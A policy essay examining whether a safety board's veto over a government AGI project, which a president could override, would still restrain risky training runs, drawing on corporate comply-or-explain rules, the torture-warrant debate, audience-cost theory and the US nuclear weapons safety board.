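# Safety vetoes that a president can override: what they achieve without being hard stops

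## What an overridable safety veto is and where one has been proposed

An overridable safety veto is a power to stop an activity on safety grounds that a named higher authority can lawfully set aside. The term matters in AI policy because of proposals for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Such a project might have a safety board of experts who would approve, refuse or object to risky steps. In the United States, the president would head the project's chain of command and would sometimes disagree with the board.

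Suppose the project's engineers want to train a new model with several times the computing power of the last one. They bring the board their evidence that the run is safe. The board finds the evidence too weak and refuses. The president, who has just read an intelligence report that a rival state is only months behind, wants the run to start anyway.

Supporters and critics of an overridable veto disagree about what the board's refusal achieves if the law lets the president go ahead anyway. Supporters argue that the president must still put the decision in writing, sign it, wait out any delay and defend it afterwards, and that these requirements will sometimes lead some presidents not to override. Critics expect habituation, in which each repeated override takes less thought and has fewer consequences, until officials treat the board's refusal as another form to fill in. Governments, hospitals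 and companies have used similar arrangements for decades, so the disagreement can be at least partly tested against evidence.

### From advice to a hard stop

A board's objection can have very different effects, depending on the powers behind it.

| Arrangement | Effect of the board's objection | What the leader must do to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pure advice | The leader knows the board's view | Nothing |
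| Comply or explain | The leader owes an answer | Give reasons for departing from the standard or recommendation |
| Overridable veto | The work stops | Take a formal decision to override |
| Hard stop | The work stops | Nobody in the chain of command can lawfully or technically set the block aside |

The largest step on this scale is from comply-or-explain to the overridable veto, because the default changes. If the president is travelling, distracted or undecided, a project under a comply-or-explain rule can continue and send its reasons later, whereas under a veto the computers stay idle until someone with the authority to override it does so.

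An override is a decision by the higher authority to go ahead despite the objection. The override clause specifies who may override, in what form, and with what delay, notice and expiry. These clauses can differ greatly. One might require the president to sign an order giving reasons, send it to Congress and wait thirty days, with permission lapsing when the training run ends. Another might require only a telephone call from an aide. The signed order is an attributable decision, meaning that the record names the person who made it. This affects how much support or trust a leader loses by overriding, and how much scrutiny follows.

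A waiver is written permission to skip a rule or review in a particular case. It has no fixed place in the table because a leader can grant one before the board has looked at anything. If a president exempts a training run from review, the president hasn't overruled anyone, and the board has no objection to publish. A president can therefore avoid even a carefully drafted override clause unless the power to grant waivers is also limited.

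A hard stop can be legal or technical. Congress could pass a statute that gives the president no power to continue the project over the board's refusal, or engineers could lock the project's computers with keys that only the board holds. The statute would count as a hard stop even though a president might disobey it, because the definition depends on what the chain of command can do lawfully or technically.

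### A board with binding votes

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes in some detail what a safety board with real power could look like. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine how to reduce the danger if the government centralises AGI development. She takes no view on whether it should.

Her board is civilian-led and made up of technical experts who understand catastrophic AI risks. An act of Congress would give it authority to permit or forbid steps in the project. She contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear energy during the Manhattan Project. Four physicists advised that committee without belonging to it, and their recommendations were not binding. Her models for appointments are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities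 Safety Board. The president appoints both bodies' members, subject to Senate confirmation. The energy department must answer the Safety Board's recommendations but may reject them.

The board would have two main decisions to make: whether the project may train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether it may use a finished model internally for particular kinds of research. Hastings-Woodhouse turns these into four possible checkpoints:

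1. before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from data;
2. after pre-training and before post-training, when engineers adjust the model's behaviour and add safety features;
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project, for instance to speed up research;
4. before the model gains access to further systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular environment. The board would set the acceptable level of risk for judging it. Nuclear regulators already work this way; Hastings-Woodhouse cites the requirement that reactor designers show that large core meltdowns are expected less than once in 10,000 years. The model would pass the checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board voted for it, though Hastings-Woodhouse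 doesn't specify the fraction. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to vote yes, so any two could hold up the run.

If the board is divided, therefore, work stops, and the people who want to continue bear a burden of proof that may be heavier than it sounds. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, but she insists on the standard anyway and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. On her assumptions, the board would refuse fairly often, perhaps for long stretches. A president impatient with the delay would repeatedly have to decide whether to override the board, and habituation is most worrying when that decision keeps recurring.

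Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could also halt a training run through a single designated contact. The staff would then have to justify the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The board would have the final say on whether training resumes if the matter isn't settled at a lower level, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites resuming after a pause as an example of a decision that should require a supermajority.

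The one power the president can use alone in this design is to order an immediate halt to training. Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind a diplomatic crisis with a rival alarmed by American progress, which the White House would learn of before the engineers did. Because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks, the president could not switch them off remotely and would have to send the order through the designated contact.

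She does not say what happens if the president orders work to continue, and her design neither includes an override clause nor states that the president lacks the power to override. She also does not discuss the removal of board members. Because the board's refusal rests on a statute, the natural reading is that it binds both the project's leadership and the president, which would make it a legal hard stop. But a president who controls the staff and helped choose the board could test that reading by asking Congress to change the law, replacing members as their terms end, or telling the designated contact to start the machines without waiting for the courts to rule.

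The same gap also affects halts that the president orders. If every resumption after a pause needs a supermajority of the board, a president who stops training for a week to calm a crisis cannot restart it alone. Hastings-Woodhouse may not intend this, since she discusses the board's final say in connection with pauses that staff begin. But a president's lawyers would notice the problem and advise against using the halt lightly. A statute could avoid it by letting the president lift a halt that he ordered for diplomatic reasons, provided the board had no safety objection.

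Hastings-Woodhouse wants to confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy, including any negotiation with rivals after a pause, to the wider policy establishment. She admits that no clear line separates the two, because worry about competitors can affect how much risk people will tolerate. A president who overrides the board might accept its full risk assessment and still think that falling behind is worse. The board's expertise gives it no special standing on that comparison, which is an argument for letting an elected official make it and for requiring him to state it openly. Her design also includes a risk monitoring team, which would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and an intelligence division, kept separate from the builders so that nobody exaggerates a rival's progress to justify speed. These would help the president make the comparison openly,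 because he would have an estimate of the danger and an independent estimate of rivals' progress when he signed the override.

### Other calls for a government project, and events up to late 2026

Most of the pressure for a government project has come from people worried about rivals, theft or private control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) emphasises espionage and sabotage. It argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the leading American laboratories, so leaving things as they are is too dangerous.

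Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence needs a "sane chain of command" and that the country cannot leave "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". He was objecting to control by private companies and the boards above them. Within a government project, though, the same reasoning tends to favour a president who can overrule an expert board, because a board with an absolute veto would hold some of the control that Aschenbrenner wants in the government's chain of command. Someone who accepts his argument but also fears a reckless president has a reason to consider an intermediate arrangement, in which the president has the final say but must exercise it in a prescribed form.

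The US government had not taken over the building of advanced AI by late 2026. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group's job is to coordinate and advise. It has 120 days to send the president a report on subjects such as AI risks, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its charter reportedly also asks it to consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, a much weaker requirement than having to obtain permission before training. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy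 authorised by Congress. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would need such authorisation.

In November the Justice Department added its own task force, to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in announcing it that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

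Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might be able to centralise AGI development under the Defense Production Act, an existing law that lets the executive direct private companies for national defence, although lawyers dispute how much the Act allows without approval from Congress or the courts. Her board would need a new statute. A president could therefore have the project running before any board had the power to object, and would then be bargaining with Congress over limits on work already under way.

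### Comply or explain in British companies

A rule that only requires people to give reasons is weaker than a veto, but there is a long public record of how people justify departures under such rules. The best-known example is the British code of best practice for company boards, published in 1992 by a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. The committee preferred disclosure to legal compulsion. Listed companies would state whether they followed the code and give reasons where they did not, and shareholders could then judge those reasons.

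The UK Corporate Governance Code grew out of that report. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that maintains it, divides it into broad principles, which companies must apply, and specific provisions, which they may depart from if they explain why. For example, the provisions call for a chair to serve no more than nine years and for an outside review of the board's performance at least every three years. The stock market's Listing Rules require companies to disclose any departure from a provision.

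Each year the regulator reads the annual reports of a new random sample of 100 companies. The number that reported at least one departure was 64 in 2021, 73 in 2022, 63 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024). It fell to 25 in the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) and rose to 39 in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

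The number of departures collapsed between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of one provision, which says that executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce. Many companies had broken it because of contracts they had already signed. They moved away from those contracts, and by 2025 only three companies in the sample still had a pension departure to explain. A falling count can therefore mean that companies no longer have trouble meeting one awkward rule, without any change in how seriously they take the others.

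Samples of this size also vary by chance, which is enough to explain the move from 28 to 25. A jump as large as the one from 25 to 39 would occur about three times in a hundred if nothing had changed, so it is probably real, but 2026 was also the first year in which the regulator measured companies against a revised Code. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports the regulator's view that 39 is broadly in line with a longer-term pattern of about one company in three. That fits the last three reviews, which average 31, but not the three before them, which average 67.

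The quality of the explanations has always varied. In 2024 the FRC found that some companies gave no explanation, some explained one departure but not others, and some promised to put things right without saying what had gone wrong. Many of the reasons given were vague. Several companies, for example, said they had kept a chair beyond nine years because of the chair's valuable experience or knowledge, which the regulator said one would expect of any board member. Companies also often failed to say when they would comply. Of 26 that the regulator sorted by timing, 11 had complied during the year, three gave a timeline, three promised to comply at an unspecified point, and nine gave no indication.

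A year later the FRC (2025) reported that clear and specific explanations were becoming more common. Macfarlanes noted that in 2026 nearly all companies named the provisions they had departed from, but the FRC still called the quality of explanations inconsistent. After thirty years of practice, companies routinely identify their departures, but they have been slower to give reasons that would convince a sceptical reader.

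Companies told the FRC they feared that shareholders would vote against their resolutions if they admitted a departure, and some investors and voting advisers do have policies that track compliance. Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026) reported that Richard Moriarty, the regulator's chief executive, worried that such pressure leads companies to "avoid departures altogether". He pointed to Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco, which had both kept their chairs past nine years, as proof that companies may use the freedom they have. Other companies respond to the pressure by hiding their departures. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several that claimed full compliance, but when the regulator looked further, it found a clear departure that they had neither disclosed nor explained.

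This evidence supports the claim that a duty to explain can deter, since boards do change their conduct to avoid writing the explanation. It also suggests that a leader who would rather not explain will look for ways to avoid the duty, and a president with the power to grant waivers or classify documents has more ways to do that than a company chair. The regulator found the undisclosed departures because it could check annual reports against public facts, and someone would need similar access to a secret AI project to find them there.

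A good explanation does not guarantee a good outcome either. As an example of a stronger explanation, the FRC reproduced one from a company that had not held an outside review of its board's performance. The review was due in 2021. Each year, the nomination committee decided that an outside review would be of limited benefit because so many directors had changed, so the board reviewed itself in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The explanation is specific and candid, but the outside review had still not taken place more than three years after it was due. The same explanation for delaying a safety test on a powerful model would be alarming, however well written.

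The regulator's own advice partly addresses this. The FRC tells companies to describe the background, give a convincing rationale, set out the risks and what they are doing about them, say whether and when they intend to comply, and write so that an outsider can understand and be persuaded. An override clause could require the same of a president. It could also make the compliance date an expiry date for the override, after which the board's refusal takes effect again unless the president signs a new order.

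## The argument that a veto helps even if a president can override it, and the reply

An overridable veto won't stop a president who is determined to start a training run, but its supporters have in mind one who is less sure. They expect an override to leave a record, require his signature, impose a wait and hurt him politically. They also expect the override clause to give his staff a reason to fix the problem before the board objects. These effects work in different ways, and some are much easier to lose than others.

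### A record, a signature and a wait

Without a written order, the project's director can claim that the White House wanted the run, and the White House can claim that the director acted alone. The law professor Alan Dershowitz explained how requiring written orders prevents this when he defended his proposal that officials should need a warrant before they torture a suspect. His example in *Tortured Reasoning* (2004) was Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where American soldiers abused detainees. In his view, leaders denied any use of torture while letting soldiers understand that they could do whatever they had to. If only written permission had counted, the soldiers could not have claimed a hint from above, and senior officials could not have denied giving permission. In an AI project, if a manager told a technician to restart the computers after a refusal, the technician could ask to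 see the president's order.

Even with a record, nobody may feel responsible if it says only that "the administration" approved the run. Naming the person who made the decision makes that person responsible for it. In WQCS's *Rules Should Govern Torture, Dershowitz Says* (2006), Dershowitz proposed that the president himself sign a torture warrant stating, "I'm taking responsibility for breaking the law".

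The literary scholar Elaine Scarry opposes such warrants, but she explains well why a personal stake might improve a decision. In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, Scarry (2004) imagines an interrogator who believes a prisoner knows where a nuclear bomb is. The interrogator should ask whether she is confident enough to give up her own liberty for the information. If she is not, she should also doubt that torture would produce anything worth having. A president who must personally vouch for a report that a rival is months behind has a similar reason to ask how good the report is, provided he would lose something if it were wrong.

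During a compulsory thirty-day wait, analysts can recheck the report on the rival and may find that its evidence is weak, cabinet members can read the board's reasons, and engineers may find a fix. Scarry is sceptical of how much officials know in an emergency. By her count, the United States had detained 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists in the two and a half years after September 11, 2001. It had charged three with terrorism-related acts, and two of those had been acquitted. These figures show that officials can suspect far more people than they can prove guilty, though they don't measure how often presidents misjudge a rival's progress.

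Waiting can also be harmful. If foreign hackers were exploiting a flaw that only the new model could find and repair, thirty days might be far too long. A clause could allow a shorter wait in emergencies, but a president who wants to act quickly will usually believe the situation is an emergency.

### Fixing the problem before the board objects

Anticipation may matter more than the other effects because it influences every run the project proposes, including those the board does not refuse. Engineers who expect a hard question about a missing test have a reason to do the test.

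Dershowitz gives the example of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom federal agents detained shortly before September 11. Moussaoui had been taking flying lessons and reportedly had little interest in how to land. Dershowitz writes that the government did not apply for a national security wiretap warrant because its lawyers thought a judge would refuse. Expecting a refusal was enough to stop the request. The example also shows that this effect can discourage good requests as well as bad ones, since Moussaoui later pleaded guilty to terrorism conspiracy charges and a search of his computer might have been valuable.

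Scarry uses the same warrant system to support the opposite conclusion. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance had declined one of an estimated 25,000 requests in twenty-five years. She infers that a torture warrant court built on that model would not reduce torture. But a very low refusal rate could mean either that judges approve almost anything or that lawyers don't bring them weak cases, and the Moussaoui example shows that at least one doubtful application never reached the court. To tell these apart, someone would need to count the requests that officials dropped or rewrote. A safety board could keep a similar count by logging each change that engineers made to a training run because they expected the board to ask for it.

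Staff might also anticipate a board in less helpful ways, such as splitting one large run into several below the review threshold or tailoring a safety case to the members' known preferences. Each log entry would therefore need to record what had changed in the model or the experiment, because a better-written application doesn't make anyone safer.

### Who would punish a president for overriding the board?

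The theory of political cost draws heavily on the work of the political scientist James Fearon. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis between states as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down faces "audience costs", a domestic penalty for retreating in public, which rise as the confrontation goes on. Because of these costs, a leader's willingness to continue gives the adversary real information about whether that leader would rather fight than settle.

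Supporters of an overridable veto can use this argument too. A president who has promised to respect a safety board suffers political damage when he breaks the promise in front of voters, Congress and his own party. The more often he has praised the board, the greater the damage is likely to be.

By the same theory, a president's public commitments can make him less likely to accept a veto. Suppose he has already announced that the United States will have the new model by spring. Accepting the board's refusal would then mean backing down, which would do him more political damage after each speech in which he defends the run. A thirty-day wait filled with such speeches could make an override more likely. Fearon's theory is therefore a reason to require the board to vote before the president says anything in public about the run.

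Political scientists also disagree about how common audience costs are. A search through international crises since 1945 found hardly any evidence of them. Leaders avoided threats clear enough to commit them to act, and voters cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency. A president could similarly praise the board's expertise without promising to follow it, and a public that wanted to beat a rival might forgive him for overriding it. The clause would then have to work by alerting people to the danger of the run rather than by exposing a broken promise.

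In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that statutes and courts do little to constrain a modern American president, especially in an emergency, but that elections and public opinion constrain him considerably. They also argued that a president may accept limits on himself to win the trust of people who cannot otherwise tell whether his motives are good. If they are right, a hard stop that exists only in a statute is weaker than it looks, so making a veto overridable gives up less protection. But their view also implies that an override clause adds less if voters and Congress would have learned of the danger anyway, because the president's signature would give them little new information.

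### Whether having to give reasons improves the decision

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on when knowing that they will have to justify themselves makes people less biased, makes no difference or makes them more biased. They concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and how the decision was made, and has not revealed its own views. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they have done.

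A president who faces a refusal is usually in the worst of these positions. He wanted the run before he saw the objection, he knows what his supporters think, and he has to give reasons under the clause only after he has made up his mind. He is likely to produce a skilful defence of his decision. An override clause could do better by requiring the White House to state, before the board votes, what findings would persuade it to drop the run. The president would then be judged by a standard he set while he was still undecided, or at least less committed.

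Experienced professionals respond to their audiences too. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managerial accountability, put staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. It found that accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards information that the people they answered to would find acceptable. Hall (2015) lists other side effects of accountability from earlier research, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. None of these studies involved a head of government, so they are better evidence of how a duty to explain can go wrong than of how often it would in the White House.

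It also matters whether the president has to answer for how he makes decisions or for their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging people by how they decide, but also notes blind spots in that research. Voters mostly see results, which are a poor guide to decisions about rare disasters. If each run that the board refuses has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a president who overrides four refusals in a row has a 92% chance of avoiding one. He will then look like a better judge of risk than his experts, even if all four decisions were reckless.

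Dershowitz raises the same difficulty about juries. He thinks no jury would convict a torturer who turned out to be right, even if the original grounds were weak, while some juries would convict one who had good grounds but turned out to be wrong. A written order would help because it would record what the president knew and believed before anyone learned the result.

### Why critics expect the effects to fade

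Habituation begins with a run of harmless overrides. Lawyers draft the first order from scratch, the president reads it closely, newspapers put it on the front page, and nothing goes wrong. For the next refusal, the lawyers reuse the order with a new date and model name. By the fifth, the engineers have learned to keep the computers ready because a refusal lasts only until the president signs. NASA managers similarly waived launch constraints again and again before the Challenger accident. The written procedure can stay the same throughout, which makes the decline hard for outsiders to see.

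Critics also worry about false assurance. Congress may agree to fund a dangerous project because a board exists, and engineers may leave a doubtful result for the board to catch. If the president then routinely overrides the board, these people would have been safer without it, because they would have taken their own precautions. This objection applies to absolute limits too. Dershowitz says the total ban on torture had itself become a licence for hypocrisy, since officials could point to the ban while interrogators ignored it. A hard stop that a president quietly disobeys would mislead Congress at least as badly as a veto he openly overrides.

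Secrecy is the more serious problem for a government AGI project, because several of the claimed benefits depend on outsiders learning of the override. Dershowitz expects officials to hesitate before signing because they know "that the record will eventually be made public". If the order is classified indefinitely, its only readers may be people who work for the president.

A small audience might still be enough. Research on authoritarian governments suggests that elites can impose audience costs without elections if they can see what the leader has done and coordinate to punish him. For a secret American project, members of Congress with security clearances could be that audience if the law gave them prompt notice of every override and let them discuss it with one another. They could punish the president by cutting the project's funding. A fixed date for declassifying the override order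 would add a later audience, though a president near the end of his career may care little about it.

### The argument over torture warrants

The debate about torture warrants is the closest philosophical precedent for the dispute over an override clause. In both, officials are supposed to avoid an act, leaders may do it anyway in an emergency, and a formal procedure could either restrain them or make the act respectable. But most people regard torture as wrong in itself, whereas the objection to a training run is that it might cause a disaster.

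Dershowitz developed his proposal while teaching in Israel in the late 1980s. The security service there was using what it called "moderate physical pressure" on suspects, and its defenders cited the case of a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is about to explode. Dershowitz asked why Israel did not limit the practice to that rare case and require interrogators to get a judge's approval first. Israel's government and judges rejected the idea. An official commission relied instead on the defence of necessity, which excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. In 1999 the Supreme Court outlawed many of the methods but left open the possibility that an individual interrogator could raise that defence afterwards.

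After September 11, Dershowitz took the proposal to the United States. In his original newspaper column, quoted in *Torture Warrants and the Rule of Law*, he wrote that democracy requires "accountability and transparency", above all when a government takes extraordinary steps. He opposes torture, but he believes that officials would use it if they thought it could prevent mass murder. In that case, he would rather have a senior person approve it openly than have junior officers do it in secret. He prefers a judge because judges are supposed to be neutral, but he accepts that explicit approval by the executive, which is close to a presidential override, would also serve visibility and accountability.

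Dershowitz says he cannot see how a warrant requirement could increase torture, since it only adds another level of review. That is true if officials would make the same requests either way. But Judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, predicted in a passage Dershowitz quotes that once rules permit torture in defined circumstances, some officials will explore the outer limits of the rules: "Having been regularized, the practice will become regular." The extra review might then block some requests while the procedure led to many more.

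Justice Robert Jackson had made a related argument in 1944, when he dissented from the Supreme Court's *Korematsu* ruling on the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans. He wrote that a military order usually lasts no longer than the emergency, but a court ruling that approves it creates a principle that lies about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. Dershowitz replies that the Court's open approval helped make *Korematsu* infamous, and that Israel's judges could outlaw brutal methods in 1999 because a commission had openly described them. Both examples support the idea that openness helps a society correct itself. But the correction in *Korematsu* came long after people had lost their homes and liberty, and if the danger from an AI system were as great as a safety board feared, later condemnation might help no one.

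In The Nation's *The Torturer's Apprentice* (2002), William Schulz, then the head of Amnesty International USA, asked whether Dershowitz would also support warrants for police brutality and prisoner rape. Dershowitz answered with a "heuristic yes", if a warrant would bring those acts under judicial control. His answer depends heavily on his prediction that the acts will continue with or without warrants. Few people would accept a rape warrant even as a means of reducing rape, partly because they think the government can do more to stop the crime. For an AI project, the corresponding question is whether a president would defy a hard stop. If he would probably obey it, an override clause gives up protection that Congress could have had.

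Scarry mainly replies that a warrant removes the accountability it is meant to provide. Interrogators who torture without a warrant leave no better record than before. Those who obtain one leave a record, but the warrant has already excused them, so there is little left to punish in a later review. She notes that search warrants have historically shielded officers from claims of trespass. She adds that a warrant could properly test a judge's confidence only if the judge agreed to go to jail for issuing it.

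Events in the United States gave her argument some support. Mann and Shatz (2010), in *The Necessity Procedure*, write that top officials under President George W. Bush permitted torture on the basis of expert opinions from leading lawyers. Having written opinions from named experts reassured those officials. A signature therefore restrains a leader only if the document leaves him more exposed than he would have been without it.

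One advantage of an overridable veto over a warrant is that the president could not easily use it to defend his decision. A judge who issues a warrant tells an official that he may act, whereas the government's own experts on the safety board have told the president in writing that he should not. The president could get around this by asking a friendlier panel for a second opinion, so the clause should require him to attach the board's full objection to his order and answer it point by point. Scarry also argues that newspapers and human rights groups already document torture without warrants. But a secret training run has no equivalent of a surviving prisoner who can describe what happened, so the official record would matter more.

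The law professor Oren Gross, whom Froomkin (2004) quotes at length in *Oren Gross on Torture*, would instead keep an absolute legal ban on torture. In a truly catastrophic case, an official might break the law, admit it openly and leave the public to decide whether to punish or forgive. Gross says this makes torture "extremely costly" for the official, as he intends. Like Dershowitz, he wants openness, but he would not grant permission in advance. Ambos similarly argues that the ban must stay absolute beforehand, even if an individual investigator might escape criminal responsibility afterwards. Allhoff, in *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity*, also prefers a defence of necessity to warrants, which he thinks could make abuse easier.

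Two commenters on Froomkin's post identified weaknesses in Gross's scheme. If the government routinely pardons torturers, officials will come to expect a pardon and the ban will stop deterring them. And if the details are classified, the public cannot judge whether the official was right. Israel's experience is relevant to the first weakness. Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine* contrasts the 1999 judgment with the same court's later decision in *Abu Ghosh*. According to OMCT's *It’s now (even more) official*, the court has since dismissed a complaint by a Palestinian man interrogated in 2012 and 2013, and said explicitly that interrogational torture is lawful in certain circumstances. OMCT campaigns against torture, and the court's defenders would describe its rulings differently. If OMCT is right, though, forgiveness after the fact can make a practice normal without anyone issuing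 a warrant.

Applied to AI, Gross's approach would mean a statute with no override clause. A president who thought the country's survival depended on a training run would have to break the law and then ask Congress to approve it. This would deter him more than signing an override order would, but perhaps less than Gross hoped. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The remaining deterrents are impeachment, elections and reputation, which an override clause also relies on. The ban would still give engineers and officials a legal reason to refuse the president's order, although he could promise to pardon them for any federal crime.

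### A simple numerical illustration

A rough example, with numbers invented to illustrate the logic, makes these arrangements easier to compare. Suppose that whenever the board refuses a run, the president's gain from going ahead anyway is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, counting everything he cares about, such as national security, prestige and re-election. The effort, delay and political trouble of overriding the board offset 30 of that gain. He overrides if the gain is greater than 30, so he overrides 70% of refusals and the other 30% hold.

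Now suppose habituation makes each override reduce the cost of the next by a tenth. After ten overrides, the cost falls from 30 to 30 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 10.5, and only about 10% of refusals hold. Reaching ten overrides would take between twelve and thirteen refusals on average, so the board would have stopped two or three runs by then. In a secret project where an override costs only 5, the board would stop one refused run in twenty at first and fewer than one in fifty after ten overrides.

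A hard stop differs from an overridable veto because the president's obedience to it need not depend on how much he wants the run. If he obeys it half the time, regardless of the gain, half of all refusals hold. A hard stop does better than a fresh overridable veto if he obeys more than 30% of the time, and better than a worn-out one if he obeys more than about 10%. If he breaks the law only when the gain is very large, say above 80, the hard stop has the same effect as a veto that he overrides only for gains above 80.

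The share of refusals that hold doesn't show how dangerous the stopped runs were. The president lets a refusal stand when he would gain too little from the run to make overriding worthwhile. If a run's danger is unrelated to his gain, the veto stops 30% of the danger along with 30% of the runs. But a larger model may well give him more power and carry more risk. If each run's danger is exactly proportional to his gain, the veto stops the least dangerous 30% of runs, which together contain only 9% of the total danger (0.3 squared).

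| Arrangement | Cost of an override | Refusals that hold | Danger avoided if danger rises with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open project, first refusal | 30 | 30% | 9% |
| Open project, after ten overrides | 10.5 | about 10% | about 1% |
| Secret project, first refusal | 5 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Secret project, after ten overrides | 1.7 | under 2% | 0.03% |
| Hard stop that the president obeys half the time | not applicable | 50% | 50% |

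These figures leave out two important things. One is that the board can be wrong, in which case a hard stop blocks runs that the country would have been better off completing, even when the president has information that the board lacks. Whether that is a serious loss depends on how good the board's judgement is compared with the president's.

The other omission is anticipation, which favours the veto. Suppose the president loses 10 if engineers remove the board's objection, perhaps by running further tests for a month, and 30 if he overrides it. He will always prefer the fix to an override, and he will drop the run if it is worth less than 10 to him. No unsafe run goes ahead, even though he could lawfully override every refusal. But after eleven overrides of other runs, the loss from an override has fallen to 9.4, and he no longer has a reason to choose the fix. Habituation can therefore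 destroy the veto's most useful effect suddenly, while a tally of refusals and overrides shows only a gradual decline.

A better-designed clause would make it harder to override refusals of dangerous runs than of mild ones. In the earlier case, where danger is unrelated to the president's gain, suppose danger is also scored from 0 to 100 and an override costs 0.6 times the danger score. The average cost is still 30 and 30% of refusals still hold, but the veto now avoids 40% of the total danger instead of 30%. Congress could try to do this by requiring the board to publish its estimate of the risk, or by setting longer waits for higher estimates. It would not work if danger and gain always rose together on the same scale, because an override would then always cost less than the gain and the president would override every time. To stop those runs, an override would have to cost him more than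 he could hope to gain, which would leave him little use for the power.

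## The US nuclear weapons safety board: accept the advice or reject it in public

Since 1988 the United States has had a board of nuclear safety experts whose advice the energy secretary may reject, but only in writing and with published reasons. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons and handles their waste. This is a form of comply or explain, because work continues while the Board and the secretary argue, but the secretary must follow much stricter rules than a British company when explaining a refusal.

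Congress created the Board because the department both runs these facilities and regulates their safety. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, the urgency of the Cold War had led officials to put production ahead of safety. Accidents at civilian reactors, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, then made lawmakers doubt that the department could keep its weapons sites safe without outside oversight. The department's own *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) similarly attributes the Board's creation to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

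The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. About 110 staff help them watch roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly reports, which the Board publishes, and engineers write monthly ones on the other five. The Board can investigate, hold hearings and require the department to report to it, but it can't make rules, impose fines or order a plant to stop.

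The board's strongest formal power is to recommend any measures it finds necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety. It must also consider whether the measures are technically and economically feasible, according to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*.

### The steps from a draft to a repair

U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure, which lawyers cite as 42 U.S.C. 2286d.

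| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The Board sends the secretary a draft with its evidence, and he may comment | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| Recommendation | The Board sends him the final version and publishes it | 30 days for public comments |
| Response | The secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, and publishes his answer | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
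| Reaffirmation | If he rejects any part, the Board repeats or revises its advice | No fixed limit |
| Final decision | The secretary decides again, publishes his reasons and reports them to six congressional committees | 30 days from the Board's notice for the decision |
| Plan | The secretary sends the Board a plan for whatever he has accepted | 90 days, plus 45 if he explains the delay to the Board and Congress |
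| Repair | The department completes the plan | One year, or a report to Congress with reasons and a new date |

A secretary who wants to refuse must therefore do so twice, the second time after receiving the Board's reply. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that by then he is likely to defend his first answer. The draft stage, which Congress added in 2013, is better timed because the secretary sees the evidence before he has committed himself. But although the Board must publish its final recommendation and the secretary's related letters, it does not have to publish a draft that it drops. If the secretary talks the Board out of an objection at this stage, outsiders may never learn of it.

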